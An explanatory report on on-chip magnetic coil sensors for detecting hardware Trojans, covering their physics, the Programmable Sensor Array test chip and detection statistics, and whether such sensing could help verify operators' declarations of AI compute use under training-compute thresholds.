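# On-chip electromagnetic sensing, hardware Trojan detection and the verification of AI compute use

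## Background: compute declarations, hardware Trojans and side channels

On-chip electromagnetic sensing measures a chip's magnetic field with small coils in the chip's own metal layers. Every electric current produces a magnetic field, and the currents in a chip change with the work it is doing, so a recording of the field is also a rough record of the chip's activity. Engineers have used such coils on small test chips to look for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit. People who work on AI governance want a physical measurement that would let an outside party check what a company says about its use of AI chips.

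### Accelerators, operations and thresholds

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), that quickly performs the arithmetic AI models require, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces a model. The chips process enormous amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the chips use the finished model to compute replies to requests.

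The usual unit for the amount of such work is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, because chip makers usually state the speed of their chips that way. Where a developer has not published a total, Epoch AI estimates it by one of two routes. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, times the operations per second that each can perform, times the share of that speed they really reach, times the duration. The other starts from the model. In a standard language model each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, two when the model makes its prediction and four when the program works out the adjustment. That gives a simple formula:

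training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would finish the training in 26 days.

Such totals have triggered legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying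 Responsible AI Development*). The order also covered cloud companies with clusters that could exceed 10²⁰ operations per second (the top speed of about 100,000 H100s) and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives several reasons to count training operations, even though the concern is what a model can do. Developers can calculate the figure before they release a model and estimate it before they train one. It rises with cost, so a threshold spares small developers. A third party, such as a cloud provider, can verify it without learning the developer's secrets. The paper also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, since some high-compute models are harmless and some low-compute models are not.

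### What operators declare

In this report, the operator is whoever owns or runs the accelerators. A declaration is the operator's statement of what kind of work they ran, how much of it, and when and where. The verifier is the outside party that checks the declaration.

A declaration can be a single number, the total compute used to train one model, or a full set of accounts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every workload with its type, its owner or user, the type of GPU, the GPU-hours and the time window. The company would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, sort the work by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's example, 64 percent of compute goes to research on making models more capable, 19 percent goes to serving customers and 7 percent sits idle. A third-party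 auditor would then verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development. They estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead, but nobody has yet run the scheme.

Some of this has begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside.

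### Why outsiders cannot easily check the figures

All these rules and proposals depend on numbers that come from the operator. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of confirming that a reported total is accurate, or that a developer has disclosed all the relevant training runs.

Outsiders can estimate training compute themselves, but their estimates can be badly wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for the company's Claude models had typically been too high. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Days earlier, David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, had put leading models at roughly 10²⁷, as EconoTimes reported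 in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both may be right about some models, since Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every Claude model. But a tenfold difference is as large as the gap between the European threshold and the former American one.

The error can come from the assumed number of parameters and amount of training data. Commenting on a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The new assumptions were 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which give about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in the formula above. Both sets of assumptions looked reasonable from outside, but the results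 differ by a factor of four.

Laboratories keep these inputs secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Corrections therefore come from the companies, when they choose to make them. The blogger Willison (2025) passed on an earlier correction in March 2025, in a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick. After an article was published, Anthropic had contacted Mollick to say that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

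Lower totals also make a verifier's work harder, because a run that needs fewer chips is easier to overlook. backslashN called the news very bad for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov was less sure, replying that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would also leave more declarations to check.

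### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace external oversight. Its *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and its location among the things outsiders could verify now or in the near future. Human auditors and whistleblowers could each do part of this. The Board also considers the hardware itself, because accelerators are physical objects that cannot be copied like files, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

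A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or around AI hardware that helps verify or enforce a rule on how the hardware is used. O'Gara and colleagues count network cards and switches as AI hardware, along with accelerators, and note that a firmware or driver change may sometimes be enough to implement a mechanism. They describe four kinds of mechanism.

*Verifiable training and inference* is the kind closest to the declarations described above. Its simplest form is compute accounting, in which a meter on the chip records clock cycles or another indicator of activity, and a security module signs the reading with a secret key that only that chip holds. The verifier can use the matching public key to confirm which chip the reading came from, but the signature does not show that the meter measured correctly. Workload classification is more ambitious and aims to distinguish AI work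 from other computing, or training from deployment, by signs such as the number of accelerators, steady high utilisation and the pattern of traffic between chips. The most ambitious form would confirm properties of the model or its training data, for example that the developer has run certain safety tests, without showing the verifier the model.

*Verifiable cluster configuration* would show how many accelerators an operator has connected with high-speed links. Without this, a verifier could receive accurate readings from half a cluster and not know the other half exists. The same functions could also limit how many chips work together, if the risks justified it.

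*Location verification* uses signal timing to limit how far a chip can be from a known place. A server there sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is within about 150 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the area. The main purpose is to show that chips have not gone to places barred by export controls.

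*Offline licensing* is a means of enforcement in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a cryptographic key from a regulator, and it expires after a set amount of computation.

These mechanisms vary widely in how close they are to use. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms by readiness and finds that those a treaty would most need, including on-chip metering, are the least mature. The H100 already has operation counters, but its makers meant them for debugging, not regulation. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread. The experts the UN Board consulted disagreed even more widely, with answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

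The Board therefore also discusses devices that engineers could add to existing machines, such as power meters that detect tampering. These would measure how much energy a chip uses over time, but not what it computes. Magnetic sensing would be another physical measurement of this kind. It may give more detail because coils at different places on a chip can pick up different parts of its activity, while a meter on the power supply measures only the total.

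### Hardware Trojans

Anyone who relies on a meter or lock inside a chip has to trust the chip. The UN Board raises this concern too, saying that rival states would have to audit the components jointly before either could be confident that they contained no secret "backdoors".

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, made during design or manufacture. Hardware security researchers have studied such changes for years. A Trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger waits for a condition, such as a particular value on a set of wires or a certain number of clock cycles. The payload then does the damage, such as leaking a secret key, corrupting a result or shutting the chip down. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active.

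The trigger defeats ordinary testing because the chip gives correct results until it occurs. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion values every second would need up to 585 years to go through the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values.

A Trojan can enter a chip at many points. A dishonest engineer can add one to the design, or it can arrive in a ready-made circuit block from another firm or through the software that turns a design into a physical layout. The factory can also add one by altering the patterns from which it prints the circuit. In *A Survey of Electromagnetic Radiation Based Hardware Assurance and Reliability Monitoring Methods*, Vutukuru, Emmert and Jha (2024) attribute this exposure to a global supply chain. They distinguish digital Trojans, which change logic gates or memory cells, from analog ones, which add unwanted electrical effects to a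 circuit. They also note that an attacker may place a Trojan outside the chip, in the wiring around it.

### Side channels

A dormant Trojan may leave every output correct but still draw a little current. Researchers therefore look for it using side channels, which are physical by-products of computing, such as power draw or magnetic fields, that carry information about the computation. Similarly, someone listening to a washing machine in the next room can tell whether it is filling or spinning and when the cycle ends, but not whose clothes are inside.

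Side channels first became known as a weakness. Attackers have recovered encryption keys from the electromagnetic emissions of chips that were working as designed. Defenders can use the same emissions to look for Trojans. Vutukuru and colleagues compare three side channels for Trojan detection. Power measurements require access to the supply lines and are sensitive to noise. Timing measurements can reveal a Trojan that slows a signal path, but the tester must separate that delay from the ordinary variation between chips. Electromagnetic measurements need no contact with the power lines and can show which region of the chip a signal comes from. However, a probe outside the chip is sensitive to its exact position and to surrounding noise, so some engineers have built the sensor into the chip.

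Trojan detection tests whether a circuit is what its designers intended. A verifier of compute use would instead check whether the activity of a circuit, which may be sound, matches a declaration, on a machine whose owner might want to hide a mismatch. The first question is whether sensing built to find altered circuits can also check how an operator uses an unaltered one. The second is how much trust the results on Trojans justify in the governance hardware itself, since every meter, lock and sensor is also a circuit that one party designed and another manufactured.

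## How magnetic sensors built into a chip detect and locate a Trojan

A Trojan needs electric current to operate, and a coil built into the chip's metal layers can turn changes in that current into a measurable voltage. How well this works depends heavily on the coil's size and position. Engineers at the University of Florida tested the idea on a small encryption chip with four Trojans and a grid of reconfigurable coils above them.

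### From a switching transistor to a voltage in a coil

A digital chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire, high for 1 and low for 0. When a logic gate changes its output from 0 to 1, a transistor connects the output wire to the power supply, and charge flows in until the wire reaches the supply voltage. The current during that moment is

i = C × dV/dt

where i is the current in amperes, C is the capacitance of the wire (the charge it takes per volt, in farads) and dV/dt is the rate at which its voltage V rises. A short wire with a capacitance of 2 femtofarads (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ farads) that rises by 1 volt in 50 picoseconds draws 40 microamperes on average. After that the current almost stops until the gate switches again. A clock signal keeps the gates in step, so thousands of them switch shortly after each tick and the chip draws its current in bursts.

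These bursts travel through the power grid, the mesh of metal wires that supplies the whole chip. In *HT-EMIS*, Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2023) repeat the common view that the grid produces most of a chip's electromagnetic emission because it carries the largest currents. The emission at any point depends on its distance from each active part of the grid, and therefore on where the designers placed the gates. The upper metal layers matter most for a sensor above them. Das, Danial and colleagues (2020) took measurements inside a 65-nanometre encryption chip and found leakage from its upper metal layers.

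A current in a long straight wire produces a magnetic field of strength

B = μ₀ × I / (2π × r)

where B is the field in teslas, I is the current in the wire in amperes, r is the distance from the wire in metres, and μ₀ is a constant of nature, about 4π × 10⁻⁷ tesla-metres per ampere. Ten micrometres from a wire carrying 1 milliampere, the field is 20 microteslas, a little under half the strength of the Earth's. On a real chip the supply current flows out along one wire and returns along another nearby. The two fields largely cancel at a distance, so the total falls off faster than the formula suggests. For a small closed loop of current, seen from far enough away, the field falls with the cube of the distance: twice as far away, it is one eighth as strong. A sensor a few micrometres above the circuit therefore has a large advantage over an off-chip probe outside the package.

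Faraday's law gives the voltage that a changing field induces in a coil:

E = −N × dΦ/dt

Here E is the voltage between the two ends of the coil, N is the number of turns, and Φ is the magnetic flux through one turn, in webers. The flux is the part of the field that passes straight through the coil, multiplied by the coil's area. If the field varies across the coil, Φ is the sum of this product over small patches of the area. dΦ/dt is the rate at which the flux changes, and the minus sign means the voltage opposes the change.

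Suppose the field from a burst of 1 milliampere averages 5 microteslas over a square coil 100 micrometres wide. The flux through each turn is then 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ webers. If the burst builds up in one nanosecond, the coil produces 50 microvolts per turn, or 0.3 millivolts with six turns of the same size. An amplifier can handle a signal this small, but noise is a constant problem at that level.

The voltage in a coil depends on how fast the magnetic flux through it changes, so a coil does not respond to the Earth's field or to a steady current, however large. For a current that rises and falls f times a second, the peak voltage in a coil of N turns is 2π × f × N times the peak flux, so doubling the frequency of the same current doubles the voltage. To measure steady currents as well, engineers add another type of sensor. *A Hybrid Magnetic Current Sensor With a Multiplexed Ripple-Reduction Loop*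 (Jouyaeian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a sensor that uses coils between 10 kilohertz and 5 megahertz. Below 10 kilohertz, it uses Hall plates, which produce a voltage from the field itself.

Another alternative is the magnetic tunnel junction, which has two magnetic layers with a thin insulator between them. A magnetic field turns the magnetisation of one layer, and the junction's resistance changes with the angle between the magnetisations of the two layers. In *Intelligent Electromagnetic Sensors for Non-Invasive Trojan Detection*, Chen, Kan and colleagues (2021) put the highest resistance of a typical junction at about three times the lowest. They expect a signal of some millivolts when the current changes by some milliamperes, much more than the coil in the example above would give. The University of Southern California holds a 2025 US patent, Jacob and Jaiswal's *Magneto-electric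 sensor for hardware trojan detection*, on an array of such junctions for finding Trojans. However, the factory has to add special magnetic materials on top of the finished chip, while a coil needs only the metal that every chip already has.

### Why one large coil misses small circuits

A coil much wider than a small circuit's current loop picks up little of the circuit's magnetic field. The current flows from the supply through the gates and back, and every field line that rises inside this loop comes down again outside it. A wide coil encloses most of the returning field as well, so the two parts nearly cancel. In a field that points the same way everywhere, there is no such cancellation, and a larger coil can collect more flux.

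For the simplest case, a small current loop at the centre of a circular coil in the same plane, the remaining flux per turn is

Φ = μ₀ × I × a / (2R)

where I is the current in the loop, a is the loop's area and R is the radius of the coil. Doubling the coil's radius halves the signal. Coils of the same radius would also give different results at different places, because a loop near the edge of a coil has more of its returning field outside. Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2024), in *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, state the effect more strongly and say that a small loop of flux inside a large sensor induces no voltage. The formula shows that this is the limit for a very large coil. In practice some signal survives, but it competes with the changing fields of everything else under the coil.

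A large coil also gives only one reading for the whole chip, so it cannot show where a signal comes from. Several small coils would solve both problems, but each covers little of the chip and has little area to collect flux. The best coil size is therefore close to the size of the circuit the engineer is looking for, but the engineer doesn't know a Trojan's size in advance.

Users of off-chip probes face the same choice, with the added difficulty that the probe is farther from the circuit. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) begins with a search for a good place to put a 1.25-millimetre probe. The researchers divided the surface of an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure after manufacture, into an 8-by-8 grid and measured at all 64 points. The signal swung by 60 to 80 millivolts with an encryption circuit on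 the chip, and by 32 to 37 millivolts without it. A whole encryption circuit only about doubled the reading, and a Trojan is usually a small fraction of that size.

### The single-coil sensor

*Runtime Trust Evaluation and Hardware Trojan Detection Using On-Chip EM Sensors* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes the simpler of the two Trojan sensors considered here. The sensor is meant to monitor a chip while it is in use, because some newer Trojans have such rare triggers and weak emissions that a check before delivery can miss them. It is a single coil in the top metal layer, above a circuit for AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a widely used method of scrambling data with a secret key.

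Vutukuru and colleagues describe the construction in more detail. The chip was made with a 180-nanometre process, which is old and cheap. The engineers copied the shape of the coil from a commercial hand-held probe and connected the sensor to four contact pads, for power, ground, sensor input and sensor output. The output is the voltage between the coil's two ends. The coil gave a cleaner signal than an external probe, both in simulations and in measurements on the finished chip. He and colleagues reported detecting four types of Trojan with it.

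Vutukuru and colleagues call the single coil's detection accuracy high, while Wang and colleagues call its detection rate low. Wang and colleagues say a single coil cannot detect a Trojan of only a few gates and needs more than 10,000 measurements to detect a larger one. They were presenting a rival design and do not report testing the single coil on their own chip, so the comparison is between two separate experiments. Their criticism is still consistent with the physics of cancellation.

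Wang and colleagues estimate that the single coil also takes up all the room for wires in the top metal layer. Chip designers normally want that layer for the power grid and other long connections because its wires are the thickest.

### Coils that engineers can redraw

Arrays of small coils predate both Trojan sensors. Masunaga, Ishida and colleagues (2012), in *EMI Camera LSI (EMcam) with On-Chip Loop Antenna Matrix*, built a 12-by-4 matrix of loops, each 250 by 50 micrometres, on a 65-nanometre chip. They could map electromagnetic interference to within about 60 micrometres by switching electrically between loops. They wanted to find sources of unwanted noise in ordinary designs, and their loops had fixed sizes.

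The Programmable Sensor Array of Wang and colleagues is a grid of wires that can be connected into different loops. Its 36 horizontal wires lie on one of the chip's two top metal layers and its 36 vertical wires on the other, with insulation between them. At each of the 1,296 crossings, an electronic switch in the silicon below can join the two wires. Closing the switches at the corners of a rectangle connects four wires into a loop. Closing more switches can extend the loop inwards as a spiral, which multiplies the voltage by the number of turns, N in Faraday's law. Other combinations of switches would change the coil's size or position.

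Each switch is a transmission gate, a pair of transistors of opposite types connected in parallel, which conducts well at both high and low voltages. The standard library of circuit parts had no suitable gate, so the engineers designed one with a resistance of about 34 ohms when closed. They tried different wire lengths and widths for the grid and kept those that gave the strongest signal between 10 and 100 megahertz.

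The sensor array's main overheads are wiring space and chip area. Its wires are 1 micrometre wide and one runs every 16 micrometres, so they take up 6.25 percent of the routing capacity of the top layers. Each 16 by 16 micrometre square of the grid needs one switch of 3.2 by 4 micrometres, so the switches take up 5 percent of the chip area. The array itself uses very little power, most of it leakage through the switches.

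The sensor array also took up 12 of the test chip's 32 pins, eight to carry signals out and four to select a sensor. Four control pins can carry only 16 codes, so the engineers could choose among 16 preset coils but could not set each of the 1,296 switches independently. The published test therefore covers only those preset coils. The design would allow a more flexible search that finds a suspicious area with a large coil and then narrows it down with smaller ones, but nobody has yet shown this on the chip.

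Vutukuru and colleagues list further difficulties with building antennas into chips. The silicon under the coil absorbs some of the signal, neighbouring circuits add interference, and designers have no established rules for laying out such an antenna. The electronics that read the antenna also need area and power. In the Florida test the amplifiers sat outside the chip, so the 5 percent figure does not include them.

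Other groups have shown that coils work in ordinary 65-nanometre chips, though for purposes other than finding Trojans. *EM SCA & FI Self-Awareness and Resilience with Single On-chip Loop* describes a chip with one loop around an encryption circuit. The loop detected attempts to disturb the chip's voltage or clock and could sense an approaching probe. *Coil-Based Detection and Concurrent Error Correction Against EMFI* (Uhle, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a manufactured chip with several coils of different sizes and positions. The coils effectively detected the strong magnetic pulses that an attacker can fire at a chip to cause errors, and they added little overhead. These results are good evidence that factories can make such coils and engineers can read them, but a deliberate pulse from outside is far easier to detect than the faint field of a few hundred extra gates.

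### The test chip and its four Trojans

Wang and colleagues had their chip made in TSMC's 65-nanometre process. Its main circuit performs AES-128 encryption, which uses a 128-bit key, and exchanges data with a laptop over a serial cable. The clock runs at 33 megahertz. The chip contains 28,806 standard cells, the small ready-made logic blocks that designers use to build digital circuits.

The engineers added four Trojans, adapted from Trust-Hub, a public library of Trojan designs for researchers:

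| Trojan | Cells | Share of the chip's cells | What it does | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1,881 | 6.52% | Sends out a radio signal at 750 kilohertz | A counter reaches 2,097,151 |
| T2 | 2,132 | 7.40% | Amplifies the leakage current of a wire that carries the key | The text to be encrypted begins with a set pattern |
| T3 | 329 | 1.14% | Leaks the key in coded form | Always on by design |
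| T4 | 2,181 | 7.57% | Wastes power and may overheat the chip | Always on by design |

At 33 megahertz, T1's counter takes about 64 milliseconds to reach its value. T2 would help an attacker recover the key by measuring the chip's power draw.

T3 is the smallest Trojan and uses the most elaborate method. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a Trojan of the same family. A small generator produces a sequence of seemingly random bits, starting from the text the chip is encrypting. The Trojan combines the key bits with this sequence, which spreads each key bit over several clock cycles, and uses the result to switch eight memory cells on and off. The switching adds a slight pattern to the chip's power draw. The pattern would look like noise to most observers, but someone who knows the sequence can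 undo the coding and read the key.

Together the four Trojans make up 23 percent of the cells on the chip. Three are large, and even T3 accounts for about one cell in 88, so detecting them is little evidence that the method would detect a Trojan of a dozen gates. *HT-EMIS*, written by several of the same engineers, had already noted that critics could object to the Trust-Hub designs as larger than many other Trojans.

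T3 and T4 also needed a change for the experiment. An always-on Trojan is active whenever the chip has power, so there is no earlier recording of the chip with the Trojan inactive to compare against. The engineers therefore gave both an external switch, and the pin diagram Wang and colleagues published shows an "enable" pin for each of the four Trojans. This let them compare the same chip with a Trojan on and off while everything else stayed the same. But the test did not establish whether the array could find an always-on Trojan in a chip without such a switch. The method needs no golden chip, a chip known to be free of Trojans, only because it compares the monitored chip with a recording of the same chip made while the Trojan was inactive.

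### How strong the signal was

To compare sensors, Wang and colleagues used the same measure as He and colleagues, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 20 × log₁₀(Vsignal / Vnoise)

Vsignal is the root-mean-square voltage from the sensor while the chip encrypts. To calculate it, one squares every voltage in the recording, averages the squares and takes the square root, so that positive and negative swings do not cancel. Vnoise is the same quantity while the chip has power but does no encryption, and log₁₀ is the logarithm to base ten. Turned round, the formula gives the voltage ratio:

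Vsignal / Vnoise = 10^(SNR / 20)

Every 20 decibels multiply the ratio by ten. For the array, 41.0 decibels give 10^2.05, or about 112.

| Sensor | Signal-to-noise ratio | Voltage ratio | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable Sensor Array | 41.0 dB | about 112 | Measured on the test chip |
| Fine off-chip probe, 0.1 mm across | about 34 dB | about 50 | Estimated from the maker's documents |
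| Single on-chip coil | 30.5 dB | about 34 | He and colleagues, on their own chip |
| Ordinary off-chip probe | 14.3 dB | about 5 | Measured on the test chip |

The comparison between the array and the ordinary probe is the most reliable, because both measured the same chip. The array's ratio was about 22 times as high. The single coil's figure comes from a different chip made with a different process, so differences between the chips could explain part of the threefold gap between it and the array. If the estimate for the fine probe is right, an expensive probe outside the package can do better than a badly sized coil inside it, and some of the array's advantage comes from the size and position of its coils, not only from their being on the chip.

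The figures describe how well a sensor can distinguish a busy chip from an idle one. Detecting a Trojan is harder because the sensor must pick up some extra activity on a chip that is already busy. Roughly, if every cell contributed equally to the signal, T3 would supply about 1/88 of the total, which is 1.3 times the idle noise for the array but only 0.06 times for the ordinary probe. Real cells do not contribute equally, and a coil directly over T3 would receive more than 1/88 of its signal from T3. But the encryption circuit would still produce a much larger signal than the Trojan, so the engineers had to find a way to separate the two.

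### What the coils recorded

The researchers separated the Trojan's signal from the chip's normal signal by frequency. A spectrum shows how much of a signal lies at each frequency. A chip that draws a burst of current at every clock tick has strong lines at the clock frequency and its multiples, called harmonics. In this chip, those lines are at 33, 66 and 99 megahertz. A Trojan that changes the bursts at its own rhythm adds lines between them.

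The engineers recorded the output of each of the 16 sensors with no Trojan active and with each of the four Trojans active in turn. The spectra ran from zero to 120 megahertz in 2,000 points, and each published curve is the average of five recordings. Sensor 10, which covers more of the Trojans than any other sensor, showed two prominent spectral lines at 48 and 84 megahertz whenever a Trojan was active. Sensor 0, which has no Trojan below it, showed almost the same spectrum with and without an active Trojan.

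Wang and colleagues identify the two lines as sidebands of the first and third harmonics. A sideband appears when the strength of a regular signal rises and falls at a second, slower frequency. If f is the first frequency, m is the second and t is time, then

cos(2πft) × cos(2πmt) = ½ cos(2π(f − m)t) + ½ cos(2π(f + m)t)

so the combined signal has lines at the difference and the sum of the two. The line at 48 megahertz is 15 above the first harmonic, and the one at 84 is 15 below the third. A rhythm of 15 megahertz would therefore explain both. Wang and colleagues do not trace this rhythm to a particular part of the circuit, and it is surprising that four Trojans with such different functions should share it. It may be a property of this chip or its layout. In that case engineers would have to find the right frequencies again for every new design.

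All four Trojans produced the same lines in the spectrum, so Wang and colleagues could not tell from the spectrum alone which one was active. They then kept the spectrum analyser tuned to 48 megahertz and recorded how the strength of that one line changed over time. Each Trojan gave a visibly different pattern, which allowed them to tell all four apart. They call the combination of the two steps cross-domain analysis.

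The evidence on location is weaker than the contrast between the two sensors suggests. The engineers knew where they had placed the Trojans, and sensor 0 is not among the nine sensors they list as mainly over the main circuit, so they were comparing a busy part of the chip with a quiet one. A sensor over the encryption circuit but away from the Trojans would have been a stricter comparison, but the published spectra do not include one. The sensors also locate a Trojan with limited precision. Each of the 16 square sensing areas shares a third of its surface with its neighbours, so that no circuit falls into a gap between two coils. If the cells were spread evenly, a sixteenth of the chip would still hold about 1,800 of them. Knowing that a Trojan lay under sensor 10 would give an engineer a much smaller area to examine, but finding the Trojan within that area would still require a microscope.

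The array needed fewer than ten recordings to detect a Trojan, whereas the single coil needed more than 10,000 by Wang and colleagues' account. On average, the array detected a Trojan less than 10 milliseconds after it activated. The clock ticks 330,000 times in 10 milliseconds, so a Trojan could still do some damage before being detected. A Trojan would also go unnoticed until it activated, even if it waited three years for its trigger.

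The speed also depended on laboratory equipment. An amplifier on the circuit board strengthened the coil's signal, and a large bench oscilloscope or spectrum analyser recorded it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small board could do this work in a finished product. They cite an earlier design, 2 centimetres square, with two converters to turn the signal into numbers, a programmable chip to process them and a Bluetooth link to report the result. They did not connect such a board to the array, so the full path from the coil to the person who relies on the result remains untested.

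Supply voltage and temperature can also vary outside the laboratory. The engineers fed a test signal into one sensor while changing the supply voltage between 0.8 and 1.25 volts, and the current through the sensor hardly changed. They tested temperature only in simulation, where the sensor's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) stayed within a range of 4 decibels, a factor of about 1.6, between −40 and 125 degrees Celsius. Both tests covered only the coil and its switches. The engineers did not repeat the Trojan detection on a hot or cold chip, where the circuit's own currents would also be different.

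Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of 100 percent, based on a small sample of four Trojans. A detector that caught only half of all Trojans would still catch all four in a random sample about 6 percent of the time. The team also gives no false-alarm rate, which is how often the detector would flag a Trojan-free chip. Measuring it would take many Trojan-free chips, each running varied work for a long time, because chips of the same design differ slightly and a change of task also changes the spectrum. A monitor that runs continuously needs a very low false-alarm rate. If it makes one decision every 10 milliseconds, it makes 8.64 million a day, so even one false alarm per million decisions would mean about nine a day on every chip.

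## How a Trojan detector decides, and what it misses

A detector's false alarm rate depends on what engineers compare its readings with and how large a difference they tolerate. They can compare the readings with those from a golden chip, with those from the same chip in another state, or with a pattern that any unaltered chip should show. A lower threshold catches more Trojans but also flags more Trojan-free chips.

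Manufacturing variation complicates all of these comparisons. No factory can make every transistor exactly the same size, so two Trojan-free chips of the same design draw slightly different currents when they do the same work. A small Trojan may change the current by less than this difference.

### Comparison with a golden chip

The most direct method is to record a golden chip and a suspect chip during the same task and subtract one recording from the other. Ngo, Exurville and colleagues tried this with an off-chip probe on 65-nanometre FPGAs in *Hardware Trojan Detection by Delay and Electromagnetic Measurements* (2015). They reloaded the chips to run the same AES encryption circuit with and without a Trojan. They left the encryption circuit in place and put the Trojan in unused parts of the chip, as a dishonest factory might do with a customer's finished design. The Trojan's trigger never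 occurred during the tests.

The comparison was easy on a single FPGA. The researchers averaged 1,000 recordings of the same encryption to remove noise, then switched everything off, reloaded the Trojan-free circuit and recorded it again. The two Trojan-free results were nearly identical, and the result with the Trojan visibly differed from both. But a real tester cannot remove the Trojan from a finished chip to get a reference. The golden chip and the suspect chip are separate pieces of silicon and would differ slightly even if neither had a Trojan.

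The researchers therefore repeated the test on eight FPGAs of the same model, with Trojans of three sizes. From each recording they subtracted the average for the eight sound circuits, then added up the differences at the peaks to get one score. They modelled the scores of sound and altered chips as two bell curves of equal width, one shifted from the other. With the threshold halfway between the curves, the share of Trojans missed equals the share of sound chips flagged:

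P = ½ − ½ × erf(μ / (2√2 × σ))

Here μ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, σ is the standard deviation of each, and erf is the error function, which gives areas under a bell curve. If the curves coincide, P is one half and the detector does no better than chance. The formula gives the values in the last column below.

| Trojan's size relative to the encryption circuit | Missed Trojans, and also false alarms | Distance between the curves |
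|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 1.3 σ |
| 1.0% | 17% | 1.9 σ |
| 1.7% | 5% | 3.3 σ |

Ngo and colleagues report a detection probability above 95 percent, with 5 percent false negatives, for Trojans larger than 1.7 percent of the circuit. Both figures describe the same result, because a detector that misses 5 percent of Trojans catches the other 95 percent. Their summary omits the 5 percent false-alarm rate that the same formula implies. The rates come from curves fitted to data from eight chips, not from counting errors. A single error among eight chips would already be a rate of 12.5 percent, and Ngo and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on far more FPGAs.

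Other groups have reported higher accuracy. Vutukuru and colleagues describe a program that learned from labelled recordings to recognise changes to an FPGA's circuit, some as small as moving one logic element by one position. It was right every time on one chip and 99.8 percent of the time across ten chips of the same family, so manufacturing variation is not always a serious obstacle. However, the program was trained on examples of the changes it had to detect. Tahghigh and Salmani object that detectors trained on labelled examples may fail on new kinds of Trojan, and a chip buyer will not have a labelled example of an unknown attacker's Trojan.

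The buyer also needs a golden chip, which Vutukuru and colleagues call difficult and expensive to obtain. A laboratory can check a few chips by taking them apart, but this destroys them, so the buyer has to assume that the rest of the batch is the same. Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, warn that a factory could put a Trojan into only part of a batch if the gain justified a second set of printing masks.

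A simulation can replace the golden chip. Vutukuru and colleagues describe a method in which researchers calculated the expected spectrum from the design files, compared it with measurements of about eleven circuits containing Trojans, and detected all the Trojans. The buyer must then trust the design files and the simulation's accuracy instead of a physical chip. Tahghigh and Salmani add that the Trojans in this test were already active, which made them easier to find.

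### Comparison within the same chip

Self-referencing detection uses an earlier recording of the monitored chip as the reference. The Programmable Sensor Array's test compared recordings of one chip with a Trojan on and off. Most manufacturing variation cancels because the same transistors produce both recordings. But the engineer must trust that any Trojan was inactive during the first recording, and that nothing else has changed since.

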